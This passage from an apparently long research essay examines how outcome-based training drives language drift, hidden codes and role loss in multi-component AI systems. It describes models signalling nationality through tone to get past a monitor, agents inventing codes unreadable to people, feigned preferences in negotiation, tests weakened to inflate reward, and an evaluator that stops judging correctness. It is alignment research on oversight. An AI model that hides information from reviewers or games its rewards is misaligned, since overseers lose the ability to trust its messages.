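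Those agents, like the ones in Havrylov and Titov's photograph game, started without a language. Language models start with one, so experiments that begin with human language are more relevant. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), networks learned from 5,808 human dialogues to bargain over books, hats and balls. Reinforcement learning then rewarded one agent for the value of the items it obtained. Lewis and colleagues kept its partner frozen because they had found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". They also returned to imitating the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

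With these precautions, the trained agent could still negotiate with people. Its average score against the frozen partner was 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for an agent trained only by imitation. Against people, it scored lower than the imitation agent (4.3 compared with 4.7) because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal (67.3 percent compared with 76.5 percent). We would expect this if the agent had adapted to one particular partner, but people may also have rejected its harder bargaining.

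Researchers measured drift under joint training most directly in a translation game. One agent translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both start as competent translators, and training then rewards only the final German. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports the results in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Joint training through Gumbel-softmax raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2.

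The same paper proposed a remedy in which a student agent repeatedly learns to imitate the trained agents for a limited time. This kept the English at its original quality while the final German still improved. Joint training therefore does not have to cause drift, but training on the final score alone did not prevent it.

### Language models since 2025

The best-known recent example of drift comes from a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek used GRPO to train it to reason before answering, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

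When training the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The reward measures only which language the words are in, not what they mean.

R1-Zero wrote its reasoning for its own later use, so this is only indirect evidence about messages between components. The drift was also mild compared with RLPrompt's gibberish, since someone who reads both languages could presumably still follow much of a mixed passage.

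*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied messages between separate language-model agents. In its game, one agent sees the symptoms of a fictional alien and can treat it, while the other has the list of treatments. The list changes every round, so the agents have to communicate, and every character they send uses up time. The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds with three commercial models (GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), varying the time limit and whether the agents could discuss their performance between rounds.

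With 2,000 characters per round, the agents kept using English. With 150 characters and a chance to discuss, they often developed short codes that people could not understand. Their messages in that setting had an average perplexity of about 1,700 under GPT-2, compared with 320 for agents with a large budget and no discussions. Perplexity is a rough guide to meaning, because any heavy abbreviation raises it, even in a doctor's notes that another doctor could read.

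The agents' weights never changed. The agents developed the codes by rereading earlier rounds and agreeing on conventions, so freezing every model did not keep the messages in English. New agents, including weaker models that had not been able to invent a code, could learn one just by watching others use it.

The agents worked out these codes in discussions between rounds, so a reviewer with access to those discussions could look up what the terms meant. A reviewer would not have this advantage with a code that emerges through changes to weights, because no such discussion accompanies it.

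It is hard to find a study from 2025 or 2026 that trains several language models on one final score and measures how far their messages drift. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) still relies on an older result by Lee, Cho and Kiela to argue that readable communication does not automatically stay stable under such training. The few messages that Lu and colleagues published from NeuroMAS were readable English, but they came from a short training run, so they cannot show whether messages would drift with longer training.

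### What keeps messages close to ordinary language

One safeguard is the penalty that GRPO applies for moving away from a reference copy. For a single message, its simplest form is

β × log(p_trained / p_reference),

where the two probabilities are those that the trained model and the reference copy give the message for the same input. If training makes a strange query 1,000 times more probable, the logarithm is about 6.9. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, which removes most of a reward of 1. With β = 0.001, it is only 0.007.

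DeepSeek set the penalty's weight to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the language could change, but over 10,400 steps it did not require the model to stay close to its original way of writing. R1-Zero's mixed languages show that a weak penalty may not be enough, but they are little evidence about whether a strong one would be.

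This penalty protects meaning better than a reward for fluency does. A fluency reward would accept the query "Vienna bridges history" because it is good English. The penalty would count against it because the reference copy, given the same question about ice, would rarely write about bridges. But the penalty constrains only the sender. If the developer also trains the receiver without a penalty of its own, the receiver could learn to interpret ordinary sentences in a new way.

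Two agents that learn together can make almost any code work, but a sender with a frozen receiver can use only what the receiver already responds to. If the receiver responds well only to ordinary language, the sender gains nothing by departing from that language. Lewis and colleagues relied on this, but BiDAF and the models in RLPrompt also responded usefully to strings that no person would write. How well freezing the receiver keeps messages in ordinary language therefore depends on how the receiver handles unusual input, which a developer would have to test.

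Messages can also keep their meaning when training includes examples of the intended language. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), small agents learned to hunt prey together while also learning a simple language defined by people. When the researchers inserted their own messages, such as a report of prey to the north, the agents mostly moved as the message suggested, though the effect was less clear for some, such as a report of prey to the west. The receivers had therefore learned roughly the intended meaning.

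### What a readable record provides

Text leaves a record that people can store, search and compare. Buck and colleagues could discover by counting that 99.8 percent of the rewrites began the same way. A reviewer can also change one word in a message, rerun the receiver and see whether the result changes. People can store and alter vectors too, but they cannot read them directly.

In most of these experiments, a reader would have noticed that the messages had changed, because they contained repeated words, gibberish, poor English or a second language. Shah's worry, in the reply to jvmncs, that shared representations would become opaque therefore applies to text too, but the change is easier to notice in text. There is less evidence of messages that read normally but mean something else, though the prompt "I love my life (" comes close. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by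 Mathew and colleagues in which badly specified rewards led language models to hide information in their text.

A message can also keep its ordinary meaning but be false. Lewis and colleagues found that their agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. A reader would understand such a message but be misled about what the agent wanted.

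The record also does not show which parts of a message affect the result. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined the reasoning that single models write before they answer, and found that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning or that someone can verify the answer from it. If the same is true of messages between components, a reviewer could approve a sensible explanation that the receiving component ignores.

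Tests of meaning can fill some of this gap. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing two agents the same events and checking whether they apply a term the same way. For "frozen over", we could give both agents descriptions of rivers with different amounts of ice and count how often they disagree. The agents are then limited to terms that pass, and they repeat the test later to detect drift. The method reduced disagreement by 51 percent in an experiment with fine-tuned language models. But two agents that drift together would still agree, so one of them should be a person or a model that had no part in the training.

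### Why a capacity limit does not fix meaning

A discrete message also limits how much information one component can send another. Each fragment chosen from a set of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so a message of 100 fragments can carry at most about 1,660 bits. A single vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, as many as a message of nearly 4,000 fragments.

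These are upper limits, and no real receiver would distinguish every possible vector or every possible text. But the difference may matter in practice. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), agents that exchanged vectors solved more tasks than agents trained to communicate in natural language. A sender cannot pass on its whole internal state in a short text message.

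The limit determines how many different messages are possible, but not what each one means. In the last version of Kottur and colleagues' game, two answers with four possible symbols each allow 16 combinations, or 4 bits. The questioner has to learn two attributes with four possible values each, which also makes 16 combinations, so the answers have no spare capacity.

Yet the agents could still assign the symbols in many ways. There are 24 ways to match four symbols to four colours, another 24 each for shapes and styles, and six ways to match the three question symbols to the three attributes. Multiplying these gives 82,944 codes that are equally short and earn the same reward, so neither the capacity limit nor the reward favours one over another. In the code the agents learned, the symbol 1 meant "blue" in answer to a question about colour and "triangle" in answer to one about shape.

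A text message of 100 fragments leaves far more room, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of that length, equivalent to about 1,660 bits. If ordinary text carries about 3 bits per fragment, in line with Ord's estimate for pretraining, 100 fragments use only about 300 of those bits. Even text that reads normally could carry a second message. If a paragraph has 20 places where either of two wordings would sound natural, the choices can encode more than a million different signals.

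A developer who tightens the limit on message length to restrict what components can tell each other may also make their messages harder for people to understand. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' agents wrote English when they had 2,000 characters but often abandoned it when they had 150, because plain English took too much space.

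## What does keep optimization pressure out of a component

Premise (4), that a component loses its modularity only through joint optimization, conflicts with two experiments from the previous section. Buck and colleagues' question rewriter lost its original role even though its receiver stayed frozen. The agents in GlossoGen developed codes without training, by rereading and discussing earlier rounds.

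In both experiments, a component changed in response to how well the system had done, even though all the messages were text. To find out whether a component is under optimization pressure, we therefore need to know whether it changes in response to the system's results, not what kind of messages it sends.

### A test for optimization pressure

The final score puts no pressure on a component if the component's next version would be the same even if someone secretly shuffled the scores among the system's runs and changed nothing else. "The same" covers the component's weights, instructions and stored memory, as well as any decision to keep or replace it.

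With this test, we can repair the barrier argument. The final score cannot take away a component's role if three conditions hold:

- People could state and check the role to begin with.
- Nobody, and no software, changes, keeps or replaces the component in response to the final score.
- The component's inputs stay similar to those on which people checked it.

None of these conditions involves gradients or discrete messages. The second is the hardest to meet, as the query writer in our search system shows.

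| What the developer does | Does the final score shape the query writer? |
|---|---|
| Trains both language models on the final score | Yes |
| Freezes the search tool and the answer writer, and trains the query writer on the final score | Yes |
| Trains the query writer, with its own weights, on reviewers' grades for its queries | No |
| Uses the same grades, but trains the answer writer on the final score with the same weights | Yes, through the shared weights |
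| Replaces the reviewers with a model that predicts the final score | Yes, through the grades |
| Freezes the query writer, but swaps it for any version that scores higher | Yes, through the choice of version |

### Frozen components and their neighbours

Freezing a component shields only that component from optimization pressure. If the developer freezes the search tool and trains the query writer on the final score, the query writer is under as much pressure as before, because its update never contained a term for the search tool. Freezing may even make the tool's quirks easier for the query writer to exploit, because they stay the same throughout training. Similarly, freezing Kimi K2.5's sub-agents does not shield the orchestrator that directs them.

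The frozen component can also end up doing a different job because neighbouring components change what they send it. The search tool might behave exactly as it did when reviewers tested it, but they tested it on ordinary queries, and it may now receive strings of repeated keywords.

There is evidence of this dependence in commercial systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. They found that prompts, tests and surrounding code become tied to the behaviour of one particular model. Switching to a newer model can then break the system, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one.

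Optimization pressure can also reach a component through selection. The engineers in these interviews tried the most powerful models they could get and chose among them by how well the whole system performed. Even if the chosen model never changes, the final score determined which model the system uses.

### Training a component on its own task

A developer could instead train the query writer on how good its queries are, without using the final answers. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, tested something close to this. Their system has a searcher, which sends queries and collects documents, and a generator, which writes the answer. They compared three rewards for the searcher:

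- its own task, with a reward of 1 if the evidence is sufficient to answer the question
- the final answer, with a reward of 1 if the generator answers correctly
- a combination, with a reward of 1 if the evidence is sufficient and the generator does not decline to answer

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score over seven sets of questions was 45.0 percent when the searcher was rewarded for its own task, 45.6 when it was rewarded for the final answer, and 47.2 with the combined reward. The small gap between the first two comes entirely from one set of 125 questions. On the other six, the own-task reward did slightly better. Keeping the final answer out of the searcher's reward therefore lowered the average score very little here, but the higher score with the combined reward, which adapts the searcher to what the generator can use, gave developers a reason to use it.

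Even the own-task reward did not really isolate the searcher. To save computation, Park and colleagues judged evidence sufficient if a document contained the reference answer or if the generated answer matched the reference. A correct final answer could therefore earn the searcher a reward directly. The searcher and generator also shared one set of weights, and each update used the sum of their losses.

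When roles share weights, training one role can also affect the others. After the main training, Park and colleagues trained the shared model for roughly 100 more steps on the generator's reward alone, which raised the average score by 0.7 points. They say this preserved the search behaviour, but every step changed weights that the searcher also uses.

Optimization pressure on one component often reaches others because components often share weights. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes using one model for all roles, with a different prompt for each, as the predominant approach.

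One role can also dominate the shared weights without anyone intending it. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged each output's loss over its own tokens, which makes a token in a 20-token verdict count 50 times as much as one in a 1,000-token solution. On mathematics problems, the roles that wrote short final decisions got much more than an equal share of the gradient, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly.

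Separate weights prevent this, but the component's own reward must also be independent of the final score. Optimas fits its local rewards to the results of whole runs, so they are not independent of that score.

### Approval without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that keeps later results out of the reward for each step. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards for successive steps, and let γ be the discount factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the first step to maximize the expected value of

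r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA chooses it to maximize

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

In the search system, an overseer might grade the query "Danube Vienna frozen over year" 0.9 and "Vienna bridges history" 0.2. If the second query happens to lead to the right answer, ordinary reinforcement learning would give it the final score of 1 as its reward. Under MONA, its reward stays at 0.2, so the right answer does not train the query writer to repeat it.

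Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step task in which the first step passed text to the second. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote a fictional loan application to remove the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

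With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh applicant with a low margin between income and expenses, but for an English applicant with identical finances, it wrote that the margin "needs careful consideration". When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the accuracy of the decisions fell sharply.

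The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The same model wrote the summaries and made the decisions, so rewards for good decisions did change the weights that wrote the summaries, but feedback through shared weights is not always strong enough to matter.

This is a clearer example than the previous section's of a message that reads normally but carries a second meaning. The penalty doesn't seem to have caused this, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid the information in its tone.

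Approval protects a component only if the approval does not depend on the outcome. Another version of the experiment replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the decision maker read each summary and its decision determined the approval. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

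The outcome can also influence the reward less directly, through the overseer's estimate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who uses a prediction market to estimate how useful a summary will be. Traders who notice the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

With MONA, a model can still gain reward by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good, or by cheating within a single step.

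### What MONA costs

MONA should normally receive less of the measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not maximize the total. This can help when the measure is flawed. In another experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced very simple tests, and code that passed them but failed better tests. MONA received less reward during training, but its code scored higher on the better tests.

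The loss is real when people do not understand a good strategy. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low grade. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a forum post about an earlier form of the same idea, is more pessimistic. It accepts that the method avoids rewarding an AI for seeking power in the world, but expects it to make advanced systems far less useful. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The overseer would have to recognize this as the one useful proposal among perhaps a million similar ones, without knowing what the AI has learned during the project.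 The post adds that the method may not make today's systems any less useful, and may even improve them. Its argument also depends on assumptions about how advanced AI will work, as the post acknowledges.

This drawback should be small for the query writer, because a reviewer can judge a search query in seconds. It would be much larger for a component whose steps make sense only to someone who has followed the whole project.

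### Components that belong to separate firms

If another company runs the search engine and never sees the developer's final scores, shuffling those scores would not change the company's next update. The company's lack of access to the scores keeps optimization pressure out of the search engine, which a text interface alone would not do. This protection would end if the developer started sharing the scores with the company.

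Some information can still reach the company without such an agreement. The company can record the queries, and a second query on the same topic may indicate that the first one failed. If the company trains on those records, it is using a rough measure of the developer's results.

Customers also choose between suppliers, which puts some pressure on a supplier's model even if the supplier never sees a score. In 17 of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues examined through interviews, the developers used closed models, so another firm usually controlled the weights. The pressure from any one customer is weak because the supplier serves many others with the same model.

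Like freezing, this separation protects only the supplier's component and leaves the query writer exposed.

### Ought's prediction and Vendrov's reply

These protections last only as long as developers choose to keep them. Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit, argued in 2022 that developers would face strong pressure to abandon them. It distinguished process-based systems, in which people supervise each step of a task they understand, from outcome-based systems, which developers optimize end to end for the final result.

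Ought's process-based version of question answering resembles our search system. Separate networks write the queries, select extracts and summarize the answers, and developers train each network on human examples or feedback. Training the query writer on ratings of the final answers, as OpenAI did with its early web-searching model WebGPT, falls between process-based and outcome-based systems.

Ought argued that end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure, so developers who start with meaningful components will be tempted to use it. The components would then lose their separate meanings. Its example was MuZero, a game-playing program with one network that represents the position, another that predicts how the position will change, and a third that evaluates it and suggests moves. Although the networks' names suggest separate roles, joint training only requires them to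 work well together, so the second network need not contain a model of the game that people could interpret.

Ought also thought that process-based systems might sustain themselves. For example, if one part of such a system proposed changing some weights to raise a global measure, another part would review the proposal and reject it because the change would leave a component without a clear role. Ought acknowledged that this works only within individual systems, and only if there is a fairly clear line between components with a role and those without one.

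In a comment on Ought's post, Ivan Vendrov asked why a system's maintainers would add such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimize for the outcome. He thought modular systems were more likely to win because their parts are reusable. For example, the maker of a robotic arm could train a single network to turn camera images into movements, or combine a general vision network with a general action network. The general networks would probably be much cheaper because many products would share the cost of training them. Vendrov added that this holds as long as training costs more than running the networks.

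### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Most developers of deployed systems have so far not used end-to-end training. Pan and colleagues found that 70 percent of the teams they interviewed relied on prompting ready-made models and did not train the weights further. Practitioners preferred this to reinforcement learning because prompts needed less data and were more robust to model upgrades. The data date from April to November 2025 and come mostly from people in the researchers' professional networks, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely.

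This supports Vendrov's point about reusable parts. One exception also fits his condition about costs. A team with a very high volume of work found closed models too expensive to run, so it trained an open model for its own task.

The study gives less support to the idea that process-based systems sustain themselves. Teams gave up some capability to keep control, and 68 percent of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. They did this for reliability, so they would accept joint training if it made the system more reliable. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or A/B tests, which compare two versions with real users. Many systems were therefore under pressure from overall results even though nobody trained their weights.

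Ought's claim that end-to-end training almost always helps is too strong for the systems that Zeng and colleagues tested. They jointly trained three kinds of system on mathematics and programming, using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also trained a single model on its own and put a copy in every role. Joint training improved every system over its untrained version, but the copies did as well as or better than the jointly trained models in two of the three designs. In one of these, several models answer and another combines their answers. In the other, a planner directs several workers. Each result comes from a single training run.

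Joint training had a clear advantage only in the third design, where a generator writes an answer and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back. With separate weights, this system beat the copies on mathematics at every model size and on programming at the two smaller sizes.

It was also the design in which a component's role changed most clearly. The evaluator was supposed to judge whether an answer was correct. After joint training at 1.7 billion parameters, it sent back 683 of 756 wrong answers cut off by the length limit, but only 2 of 99 wrong answers that were complete. It had learned to detect unfinished answers, which the generator could then complete. A reviewer who treated its approval as a check on correctness would be badly misled. This fits Ought's warning about the loss of meaning, and suggests that developers gain most from joint training where components can adapt to each other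 over several turns.

Drexler expected specialized components to produce better results, and recent findings partly support this. In Park and colleagues' system and most of those that Zeng and colleagues tested, separate weights for each role eventually did better than shared weights. But the researchers trained these specialized components together, with rewards that depended on how the rest of the system performed. Developers can therefore get the advantages of specialization even when the final result influences each component's training.
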